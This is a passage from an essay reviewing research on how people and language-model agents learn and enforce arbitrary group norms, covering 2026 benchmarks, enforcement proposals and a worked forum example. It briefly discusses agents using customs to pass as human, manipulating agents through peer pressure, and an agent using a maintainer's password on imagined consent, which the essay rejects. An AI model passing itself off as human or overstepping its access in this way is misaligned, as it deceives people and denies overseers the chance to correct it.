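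Heyes argues that none of this requires an inherited mechanism devoted to norms. Societies that face similar problems and share the same general ability to learn could develop norms independently. Reading, like following norms, is important and widespread, but it is too recent for evolution to have built a mechanism for it. Children's early learning of norms would be good evidence for such a mechanism only if they knew more than they could have picked up from others, and adults constantly reveal their attitudes through moods, casual remarks and teaching.

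Heyes also offers evidence that ordinary learning explains much of how people come to follow norms. Children and adults tend to treat what is common as right. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, with explanations such as "that's not allowed". In brain studies, learning that other people share one's opinion activates the same reward system as food or money. A separate norm mechanism could still exist alongside these processes, and Heyes presents her theory as a framework for testing and doesn't claim to have shown that it is right.

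In her theory, people inherit general learning processes that they share with other animals, including reinforcement learning, the method that trains the foraging agents. They also develop explicit ways of thinking about norms in childhood, building them from reasoning and an understanding of other minds as they deal with other people. She calls such a culturally inherited way of thinking a "cognitive gadget".

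On this view, the agents and Xunzi's student differ partly in how far their learning goes. If approval rewards a child as food does, the child may begin by learning much as the agents do and later come to think about the rules for their own sake. The agents don't reach this later stage because nothing in their design provides for it.

Much of the second stage fits Xunzi's view that teachers and long effort must supply what people lack at birth. Heyes likewise gives parents, teachers and elders more responsibility than a theory of inborn norm psychology does, because she thinks they pass on the ability to grasp rules along with the rules. If she is right, a generation that nobody trained would lack the old rules and also be worse at learning new ones.

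## Whether language-model agents can learn a group's arbitrary rules

Large language models learn a good deal about queues, dress codes and table manners from the vast amounts of human writing they are trained on, before they join any group. The berry-eating agents of Köster and colleagues started with no such information. The models' prior learning makes it hard to measure their normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces and to act on them. A model that waits its turn at a shop counter may have learned this from the other customers, or it may only be reproducing behaviour described in its training text.

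### Why researchers invent the rules

Researchers can separate the two explanations by making up a rule. Suppose the customers in one shop queue in a zigzag. A newcomer who joins the queue correctly almost certainly learned the rule in the shop. Silly rules suit this purpose because a newcomer cannot work them out by asking what would benefit the group, as it might with a ban on poison.

Two overlapping teams, based mainly at Johns Hopkins University, have built tests of this kind. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) uses 48 rules about how to write a message. Of these, 38, such as including a musical note or using the word "true" exactly twice, come from an existing test of how well models follow written instructions. The other ten involve made-up words, such as writing "drendal" instead of "and". *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) uses 50 rules about moving around simulated cafés,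 libraries and shops. One lets people walk only on even-numbered turns. Another assigns each person an exit door by shirt colour, a minimal version of Xunzi's allotments.

Several of the 48 writing rules require things chatbots often do anyway, such as opening with a greeting or writing at least three paragraphs. The three-paragraph rule had the highest average compliance rate, 66 per cent, but some of that may be habit. The rules with made-up words are therefore a better test of learning.

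*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) puts models into simulated group chats with realistic customs, arranged in opposing pairs. For example, one chat expects a written reply to a useful message, while another expects only an emoji. A model that always behaves in its usual way will follow the custom in one chat and break it in the other. All six models tested broke rules requiring formal address far more often than rules requiring informal address, complying on average 64 per cent of the time with the first and 99 per cent with the second. Testing them only on the informal chats would have made them look like excellent learners.

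### Finding out whose word counts

Some researchers have given a language model a separate component for dealing with norms. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) placed one agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a village of scripted characters. Everyone could harvest any of five fruits. At each step, one or more chieftains announced which fruit to pick, and the villagers criticized anyone who picked the wrong one. The villagers did not obey every chieftain, so the agent had to find out which ones they obeyed.

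The normative module prompts the language model to judge whether the villagers would criticize an action and whether a given chieftain would. Each chieftain has a weight, which falls when his verdict does not match the villagers'. Suppose two chieftains start with equal weights and the module halves a weight after every mistake. If one chieftain makes three mistakes and the other makes none, the first has an eighth of the other's weight, and the agent mostly ignores him.

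When the villagers all obeyed one of several chieftains, the agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 without the module often failed to settle on it. In another version, there was only one chieftain and nobody obeyed him. With five villagers there to criticize it, the agent with the module almost stopped picking his fruit, while GPT-4 without the module kept picking it.

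The researchers ran each setting only three times, and the agents had a lot of help in learning the rules. The chieftains stated the possible rules aloud, and villagers who criticized an offender told it what it had done wrong. In a human group, a guest who breaks a rule by wearing a yellow suit may get only a cold look, with no explanation.

### A debate that newcomers must earn

Wynn and colleagues removed both kinds of help. Their agents discuss questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam problems. Two background agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, know the group's rule and follow it. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and nobody tells it the rule. A debate goes as follows:

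1. All three agents answer the question and give their reasons.
2. The program checks whether the newcomer's latest message obeys the rule.
3. If it does, the newcomer sees the others' answers and reasons. If it does not, each of them replies only "No response."
4. The newcomer writes a new answer, and the exchange repeats for three rounds.

The newcomer mostly watches the other two at first, then takes part more often over the course of 50 questions. It has a good reason to learn the rule, because it answers more questions correctly when it can see the others' reasoning. But it can't tell from "No response." that a rule exists, let alone what the rule is.

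The researchers first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten debates. The newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30 per cent and never came close to what it achieved when the others shared their answers unconditionally. Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model, did not solve the problem with this record alone either.

They then added modules that rewrite the newcomer's draft before the others see it. A module can run on a different model from the newcomer's. They tried four designs:

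- Direct edit: the model reads transcripts of past debates and edits the draft to match their communication patterns.
- Infer and edit: the model first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit the description.
- Theory of mind: the model writes down what the newcomer believes about the rule and what each background agent seems to believe, and combines these into one guess.
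- Contrastive: the model compares messages that follow the rule with newcomer messages that the others refused to answer.

All four modules helped, but not reliably. Messages from direct edit, the simplest module, followed the rule most often, 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer and edit reached 63 per cent on Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the module models, but only 12 per cent on GPT-5 nano and 6 per cent on Qwen3 8B. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B reached 69 per cent and the other two models about 35 per cent. GPT-5 nano also runs the background agents, which follow the same rules when told about them, so discovering a rule must be much harder for it than obeying one.

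More elaborate reasoning about other minds added little. In a smaller trial with Qwen3 8B and six rules, agents with the theory-of-mind module followed the rule 20.0 per cent of the time, and 21.1 per cent with added guesses about what the others thought of the newcomer. The researchers ran each rule only once, and results varied too much between rules for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

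Performance also depended on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Use a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Control the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| Replace one word with another throughout | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | 17% |

Some of these failures have little to do with understanding a group, since a model that has correctly inferred "use the word 'true' exactly twice" can still miscount. Other failures suggest that the models were not learning rules in any general sense. When the rule required messages to open with the made-up word "gramblix", Qwen3 8B using direct edit complied 62 per cent of the time, but when the required word was "zorbax", it complied only 2 per cent of the time. A model that had learned the general idea of a required opening word should have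 done about equally well on both.

The individual figures do not all agree. Compliance with a rule requiring a tick symbol is 79 per cent in the discussion of results but 55 per cent in the table of individual rules. That table also lists 71 rules instead of 48, and 20 of the 23 extra rules have compliance rates below 10 per cent. The large differences between models and between kinds of rule are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

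### Habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer can satisfy a rule without knowing what it is by copying everything the others do. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) raises a similar problem about whole societies of language models, where researchers often treat converging behaviour as evidence of a norm. It argues that different social processes can produce the same behaviour, so researchers need to make the agents' expectations observable. For instance, a population of models that settles on a shared name has a convention, but its members may not expect anyone to object to a different name.

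Wynn and colleagues tested for over-imitation by giving the background agents habits that nobody enforced. The enforced rule might be to include a lightning symbol, while one agent also tended to add a star and another often used the made-up word "velmish". A newcomer that left out the star or "velmish" would still get its answers. They measured over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied at least one of these habits.

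Modules that followed the rule better also over-imitated more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The theory-of-mind and contrastive modules, designed to focus on sanctions, copied somewhat less. But one theory-of-mind module that correctly identified the lightning symbol also listed the star, "velmish" and the word "side" as requirements. A contrastive module did worse, inferring that every message had to contain "velmish" when the rule was to include a star.

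The researchers conclude that the models imitate without distinguishing enforced rules from noise. The modules' instructions explain part of this result. The instructions for direct edit are to match the patterns in the transcripts, so a model that copies the star is following them. Infer and edit, like direct edit, learns from background agents who are following the rule, so neither module sees refusals that could help it tell a rule from a habit.

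Copying everything can also be sensible. Suppose the newcomer has noticed four regular features in the others' messages, one of them a star, and thinks each is equally likely to be the rule. Access to the answers is worth 10 to it. If it copies all four features, it always gets in. If it leaves out the star, it has a one-in-four chance of losing 10, an average loss of 2.5, and saves only the effort of typing the star. Leaving the star out once as a test is worthwhile only if the effort it could save over later debates outweighs that loss. With 40 debates left, the test breaks even when the effort of typing the star is about 0.08 per debate.

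The theory-of-mind module's results are harder to excuse. Its instructions tell the model to look for what appears in every background agent's message, which rules out a habit that belongs to only one agent. The module was still at a disadvantage, since it received the background messages pooled, without explicit labels for who had written them.

### Copying at a price

To penalize over-imitation, Wynn and colleagues capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits. One was to open with a Shakespearean sonnet, and another was to write 26 alliterative sentences, one for each letter, before answering. A newcomer that copied the second habit would have fewer than eight words per sentence, even if it left none for the answer. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit.

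Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly all the modules and models. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the lightning symbol, much as preschoolers copy fewer useless actions when copying has a downside for them. With Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and rule-following each fell by more than half under every module. The modules and models that had copied most in the earlier test tended to have the largest declines.

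This is the researchers' best evidence for indiscriminate copying, but it is indirect, because they infer the copying from the damage. They also introduced the limit and the new habits together, though the limit by itself probably did little harm, since the newcomer's published instructions already include a target of fewer than 200 words. Several of the wordy habits, such as numbered steps and bulleted reasoning, are common in language models' unprompted writing, so some of the wasted words may not have come from imitation.

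The study also tests only one small newcomer model on one set of exam questions, and its only sanction is an unexplained refusal. It is a preprint that other teams have not yet had time to replicate. The study's modules edit each draft to fit their current guess, and nothing prompts them to leave out a suspicious habit and see whether the others still answer. Wynn and colleagues suggest designing modules that check whether the group would have refused a message without a particular feature. The failure may therefore be partly due to these modules rather than to language models in general.

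### What stronger models manage

Li and colleagues tested more powerful models and gave them clearer sanctions. In their simulation, a newcomer shares a room with other characters, each on an errand such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. When anyone breaks the hidden rule, a red X visible to everyone immediately marks the offender. At least one scripted character does not know the rule, so there are always violations to watch.

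The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. At each step it writes down its current belief about the rule, which makes part of its expectations observable. It then uses its final belief to run errands in new situations. The shortest route in these situations always breaks the rule, so the newcomer can't comply by accident. A run counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes the errand without breaking the rule.

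| Newcomer | Success in the same room | Success in a new room |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, a small model | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each of 25 rules | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 finished 95.7 per cent of its errands in the familiar room, so the errands themselves were rarely too hard for it. The results for new rooms are also encouraging, because a model that had only memorized a path through the café would have done much worse in the library. For comparison, the researchers trained conventional reinforcement-learning agents on each rule for a million steps, and the better version succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time.

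The human figure counts only the best attempt at each rule, because the researchers wanted to confirm that people could solve the task at all. Fifty people tried two rules each, an average of four attempts per rule. The average person's score could be much closer to Claude Opus 5's.

These models can tell rules from habits at least some of the time. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the background characters an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the other two, which forbade a particular door. In one of these cases it read the pauses as a sign of queueing and missed the ban on the door. Since the researchers chose rules the model already handled perfectly, the test gives little evidence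 of how habits would interfere with rules it found hard.

The beliefs the models wrote down look more like those of Wynn and colleagues' newcomers. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 per cent of the separate rules had no basis in the group's actual rule. For one queueing rule, it worked out correctly where to stand but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Such additions are often harmless, since someone who stays out of a permitted area can usually still buy his coffee, but they become a problem when there are many of them or they prevent the errand. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, sorted the beliefs into true and spurious rules, so the percentages are rough.

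### Learning from someone else's penalty

In the 2018 model of silly rules, members learn about their group by watching others enforce its rules. Li and colleagues found that language models make poor use of such evidence. The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after they watched others comply.

GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a person from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves without any penalty, but it kept the belief until it was penalized itself. Most of the human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

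If a model learns a rule mainly by breaking it, a group's silly rules are of limited use to it as evidence, because it learns little from seeing them enforced on others. The rules still let it make less serious mistakes, since walking on the wrong turn does less harm than taking someone's medicine, but the group has to put up with those mistakes.

The evidence from group chats is somewhat more encouraging. Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 short conversations with each of their six models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break a rule less often after their first mistake if they had seen more examples of others following it beforehand (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models showed no such pattern. However, the chat customs are familiar, so the examples may have reminded a model of something in its training text, which would not show that it could learn an unfamiliar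 rule such as a zigzag queue.

How people express disapproval also matters. Across the models, 80 per cent of direct complaints led the offender to apologize, change its tone or otherwise back down, compared with 61 per cent of mocking imitations. Backing down is easier than understanding the rule, since an apology works for nearly any offence. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged what counted as a violation or a repair, and the researchers warn that it may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same developer.

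### Whether training can help

Two comparisons suggest that normative competence may improve as models do. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, replacing Qwen3 8B with Gemma 4 31B inside a module nearly doubled average compliance. In the simulated rooms, the small models almost never succeeded, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded more than half the time. Neither comparison isolates the cause, because the models differ in size, training and much else.

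Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability directly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 33 of their rules and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never succeeded. Training it only to judge whether another character's move broke the rule left its success rate at zero, and training it only to choose permitted moves raised the rate to 2.0 per cent. Training it on both raised the rate to 13.7 per cent, or 7 of 51 test runs, but the model still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. This was a short training run on a small model, so it doesn't show what a large developer could achieve by trying the same with a stronger one.

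For now, telling a model the rule works much better than letting it watch. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule raised its success in the familiar room from 44 to 91 per cent. A group that can write down its rules can therefore easily help a language-model newcomer, but it is most likely to leave out the silly rules. For example, an Awá man who has only ever made dark arrows might not think to mention the colour.

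## Whether AI systems should follow and enforce arbitrary rules

An agent that has learned every rule in the Awá village, including the one about dark feathers, can still behave badly if it treats all the rules alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two errors it would make.

The first error is in prediction. Important rules tend to differ between groups only for a reason, while silly rules can differ without one. Suppose that nine in ten towns limit speed near schools and two in ten require hats in church. An agent that treated all rules alike would estimate about a 55 per cent chance of finding either rule in a new town. It would overestimate the chance of a hat rule and underestimate the chance of a speed limit near schools.

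The second error appears when a system lacks the resources to follow every rule. For example, a care robot whose battery will last for only half of its evening duties should hand out all the medicines and leave the napkins unfolded. A robot that treated the two rules as equally important would hand out half the medicines and fold half the napkins.

To avoid these errors, an agent must know which rules are silly, and this can be hard to tell, as it was with soaked maize. If an agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a strange food rule prevents an illness that would do 100 units of harm, breaking the rule has an expected harm of 5 units. The agent should keep the rule unless keeping it would do more harm than that.

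### What people would learn from the agents

The 2018 paper leaves open whether people lose information about how well their group enforces its rules when many agents ignore silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway. It also leaves open whether silly rules become rigid and lose their value as signals when agents enforce them.

The paper's model suggests an answer to the first question. In it, belonging to a group is worthwhile if more than half of the bystanders enforce its rules. Suppose agents make up a third of bystanders and always enforce important rules but never silly ones, while 60 per cent of the people enforce both kinds. A member then sees important rules enforced 73 per cent of the time and silly rules only 40 per cent of the time. If she cannot tell agents from people, and most of the violations she sees are of silly rules, she may leave a group that protects her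 better than it did before the agents joined.

If she can recognize the agents, she can disregard them when the rule is silly. When nine of every ten encounters involve silly rules, she would still learn from seven of the ten, as though the density of silly rules had dropped from 0.9 to about 0.86. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether people know when they are dealing with a machine, which is easier to tell with a driverless car than with an agent on an internet forum.

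Agents that enforce every silly rule cause the opposite problem. If agents make up a third of a group and always object to hats in the temple, but only 40 per cent of the people still do, a visitor sees objections 60 per cent of the time. A declining custom seems to have majority support, and she learns little about whether the people around her would stop a thief.

### The case for agents that take part

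Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who co-wrote the 2018 paper, has since argued that agents should help enforce norms. She makes the case with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine an agent that runs an online shop, choosing suppliers, hiring people, writing advertisements and answering complaints. Its owner cannot tell it in advance what to do in every case. A human manager fills such gaps by considering what other people would accept, and Hadfield and her co-authors think the agent must be able to do the same.

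They distinguish normative competence from compliance, which means keeping the group's rules even when nobody would notice a violation. A competent agent that was not compliant would be effective but untrustworthy.

They also want agents to join in third-party punishment, for example by refusing to trade with a firm that ignores court orders. If agents replace human trading partners and never refuse anyone, dishonest firms will have less to lose. The three writers do not want agents to act on political views of their own, so an agent should not press a supplier to drop its support for a party. But they admit that some cases are unclear, such as when a supplier's salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group. One community might want the agent to look for a different supplier, while another might think a salesperson's opinions should not affect a commercial decision.

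To settle such questions, they propose "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizens chosen by democratic procedures would write standards, produce examples and answer agents' questions as they arise, perhaps through a jury. The proposal builds on Hadfield's point in a 2025 talk, *Alignment is social*, that static documents such as constitutions are not enough.

The case for enforcement is much stronger for important rules than for silly ones. The essay's examples involve unpaid debts, bribes and discrimination, where refusing to trade protects somebody. Agents would also have the least official guidance on silly rules, which are the hardest to guess, because nobody is likely to convene a jury about a dress code.

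### Doing what such a person does

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) explains norms without assuming that people calculate rewards. It models a person as something like a language model, which continues patterns it has encountered before. In a social situation, such a person in effect asks: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

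On this theory, a behaviour is normative when a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval supports it. What norms require is largely arbitrary, and some norms do material harm. The researchers conjecture that newcomers will adopt the norms they find and that established norms will tend to last. One person breaking with a custom sets only a weak precedent, so changing it takes collective action.

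This theory describes how people behave, but it doesn't settle whether a newcomer should adopt the rules it finds in a group. That question is harder for an AI agent than for a person. A model trained on human writing may answer it as a human member of the group would, though a visitor or an employee might be a better comparison.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state and recall, from implicit norms, which repetition has turned into habit. They compare implicit norms to behaviour trained into a model's weights, which is more robust than behaviour requested in a prompt. Argument does little to change such habits. The theory therefore suggests that developers should train in the rules they want an agent to keep under pressure, and leave greetings and dress codes to instructions that a group can easily revise.

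### Reading a rule by the agreement behind it

An agent could also ask why people would have agreed to a rule. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat rules as stored results of negotiations. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and agree on what to do, but this is usually impossible, so people rely on rules, which work well in the ordinary cases they were made for. In their view, an agent should follow the rules in those cases and think harder when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

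A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" might allow a doctor's car through but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. A town might ban noise after 10 p.m., but if every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's party, the ban would protect no one that night.

Levine and colleagues score an outcome by multiplying what each person gains compared with not cooperating, then subtracting a penalty for the effort of working it out. Suppose that following the rule is worth 10 in ordinary cases and 2 in unusual ones, while simulating a negotiation always finds an outcome worth 10 but carries a penalty of 1. Before the penalty, simulating adds 8 in an unusual case and nothing in an ordinary one, so it is worth doing when the chance that the case is unusual exceeds one in eight.

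They tested this idea on four language models with 240 decisions that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. Half were hard cases, in which breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but produced the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and length.

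The test favours negotiation because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on the contractualist ideal. None of the cases tests whether a model would keep a rule that looks pointless but isn't. Silly rules are a problem for negotiation because they can look pointless when they aren't. If a man wears a hat in the temple, nobody loses anything material, so a negotiation about that one hat might well excuse him, and then the next man, until the rule is gone. Another method on the researchers' list works better here. An agent can imagine everyone ignoring the rule, and would then notice if the group lost something useful.

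Training could encourage this kind of judgement. In deliberative alignment, developers already train a model to reason about written policies before it answers. Levine and colleagues suggest adding examples of reasoning about what people would agree to, or rewarding a model for being both accurate and efficient. An agent trained this way would be better at spotting exceptions than one that simply followed the rules, but people would find it harder to predict.

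### Customs that machines keep alive

Even a rule that people once had good reason to follow can become outdated, and agents that learned it earlier may still hold people to it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and acts on it, which pulls the user back towards the recorded values. Meanwhile, conditions change, and so do the values that would serve people best.

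A simplified version, without social influence or random exploration, shows the effect. Let *v* be the speed at which conditions change, *w* the rate at which a person learns from experience, α the strength of the assistant's pull and λ the rate at which it updates its record. If conditions change steadily, the person ends up behind them by

(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, a person without an assistant lags by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 raises the lag to 0.5. If the assistant updates its record ten times faster, the lag falls to 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger "value lock-in" and recommend assistants that adapt. People may not notice the lag, because in the model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

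The model assumes that some set of values is best at any given time, which does not suit arbitrary rules. The best greeting is the one that others use, so if enough agents use a greeting, they can preserve it. In the simple model of naming conventions, where each agent remembers five partners, a new name replaced the old one once about one agent in six always used it. By the same arithmetic, if one in six always used the old name, the others could never abandon it.

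Agents therefore need to notice when people are abandoning a custom. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) presents a method for the easier case in which people state their wishes as they change. In one example, Karli tells an agent that it must share her health conditions with her children. But customs usually fade without an announcement, as hat-wearing did. An agent that follows a custom until somebody withdraws it will often still be following it after everyone else has stopped.

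### Unjust rules and false members

Other rules were unjust from the start. Punishment can keep almost any rule in place, so an agent that learns what a group punishes will learn an unjust rule as readily as a harmless one. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay partly addresses this problem by requiring the institutions that set standards to respect everyone's equal worth. It also allows an agent to break a rule deliberately to contest it. In a group without such institutions, being good at learning and following the rules gives an agent no reason to object to unjust ones.

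A reasonable rule can also become unjust when an agent applies it without judgement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs and so exclude members of minorities who have reclaimed the words.

Asking what people would agree to gives some protection, because anyone a rule harms would object. But what they would agree to depends on what they would have without an agreement. Suppose two people can share 10 if they cooperate, while alone one would have 6 and the other nothing. If they choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains, each gains 2, and they end up with 8 and 2. The person who started with nothing is better off, as Xunzi's junior may be, but the gap between them is still 6.

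Wynn and colleagues warn that models able to adopt unspoken conventions could also make manipulation and "deceptive conformity" easier. Groups often treat knowledge of small customs, such as slang, as evidence that someone has spent time among them, but it stops being good evidence once a machine can learn the slang in seconds. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests certifying agents' identity and conduct, though the certificates websites use today do not check behaviour.

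People could also use customs to deceive agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that agents based on large language models tend to yield to perceived peer pressure. A few accounts working together might persuade an agent that members of a group always share their passwords.

### A forum with a set greeting

Suppose a company's agent joins the forum of a software project the company depends on. Members begin every post with "Good harvest", an old joke, and ignore posts without it.

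Ordinarily, the agent should write "Good harvest". The greeting takes two words, harms nobody and gets the company's questions answered. If the agent is unsure which of the members' habits are required, it can ask. It should also say that it is an AI, so that members can decide how much its good manners should count. If the moderators introduced the greeting to keep machines out, the agent should not use it without their permission, because it would be passing itself off as a person.

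Suppose the agent discovers that the project's latest release deletes users' files. It should still include the greeting in its warning, since members would ignore the warning without it. Following the custom delays the warning only if the agent hasn't yet worked out the greeting. If 200 people install the release every hour and learning the custom would take half an hour, waiting would expose another 100 people. In that case, the agent should post at once, write to the project's maintainers directly, and apologize later if anyone minds.

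The important rules still apply in the emergency. If the fault were a security hole, a public warning might help thieves, so the agent should report it privately through the project's procedure. It also should not use a maintainer's password to withdraw the release. Levine and colleagues' method might permit this because the maintainer would surely agree. But the agent may have misjudged the fault or the maintainer's wishes, and the maintainer has no chance to correct it. An agent should need much stronger grounds to use the password on imagined consent than to omit a greeting.

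The hardest case is when a moderator asks the agent to stop answering a newcomer who leaves out the greeting. The agent should first remind the newcomer in public and then answer, because a reminder shows everyone that somebody upholds the custom, whereas silence could mean that nobody has read the post.

Silence from agents could also make the custom stricter unintentionally, because agents may notice missing greetings more reliably than people do. Suppose that ten members read each post, and that each fails to notice a missing greeting one time in ten and replies anyway. A newcomer who omits the greeting then has a 65 per cent chance of at least one reply. Replacing five of the ten members with agents that always notice would lower that chance to 41 per cent.

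If the moderator insists on enforcing the greeting rule, the agent can leave the newcomer's routine questions to others, as long as it has told him why. It should still pass on any urgent warning from him, and it should let people decide whether to ban him. The agent should refuse to enforce the rule at all if it is a pretext for excluding certain people, for instance if members forgive regulars who forget the greeting but ignore newcomers with foreign names.

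### What Xunzi would add

Xunzi would consider the agent's role before deciding whether it should follow or enforce a rule. In the village drinking ceremony he describes, the host, the chief guest and the other guests have different duties. The company's agent is at most a guest on the forum, and a guest should greet people properly without disciplining the other guests. This supports the decision about the newcomer and helps answer the question Leibo and colleagues leave open about what kind of person the agent should take itself to be. If the members appointed the agent as moderator, it would have more reason to enforce the greeting.

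Xunzi would also favour telling the newcomer about the custom, since he compared ritual to the markers at a river crossing, which he wanted to be clear. The gentlemen he describes pray for rain without believing that prayer brings it, so he would see nothing dishonest in an agent that writes "Good harvest" without caring about harvests.

Xunzi's theory is less helpful on other questions. It does not cover machines, which have no parents, no rank and perhaps no desires for ritual to satisfy or train. It also gives the forum's members no procedure for dropping the greeting, because in his account sages and kings make the rites and later generations keep them.

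Xunzi's protection against unjust rulers is also weaker in a world with many agents. He expected a tyrant to fail because the people would not fight for him, and the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly depends on citizens refusing to carry out unlawful decrees. An agent that follows whatever rules its group enforces would not refuse. A ruler with enough such agents could do without his subjects' cooperation, a possibility Xunzi did not provide for.
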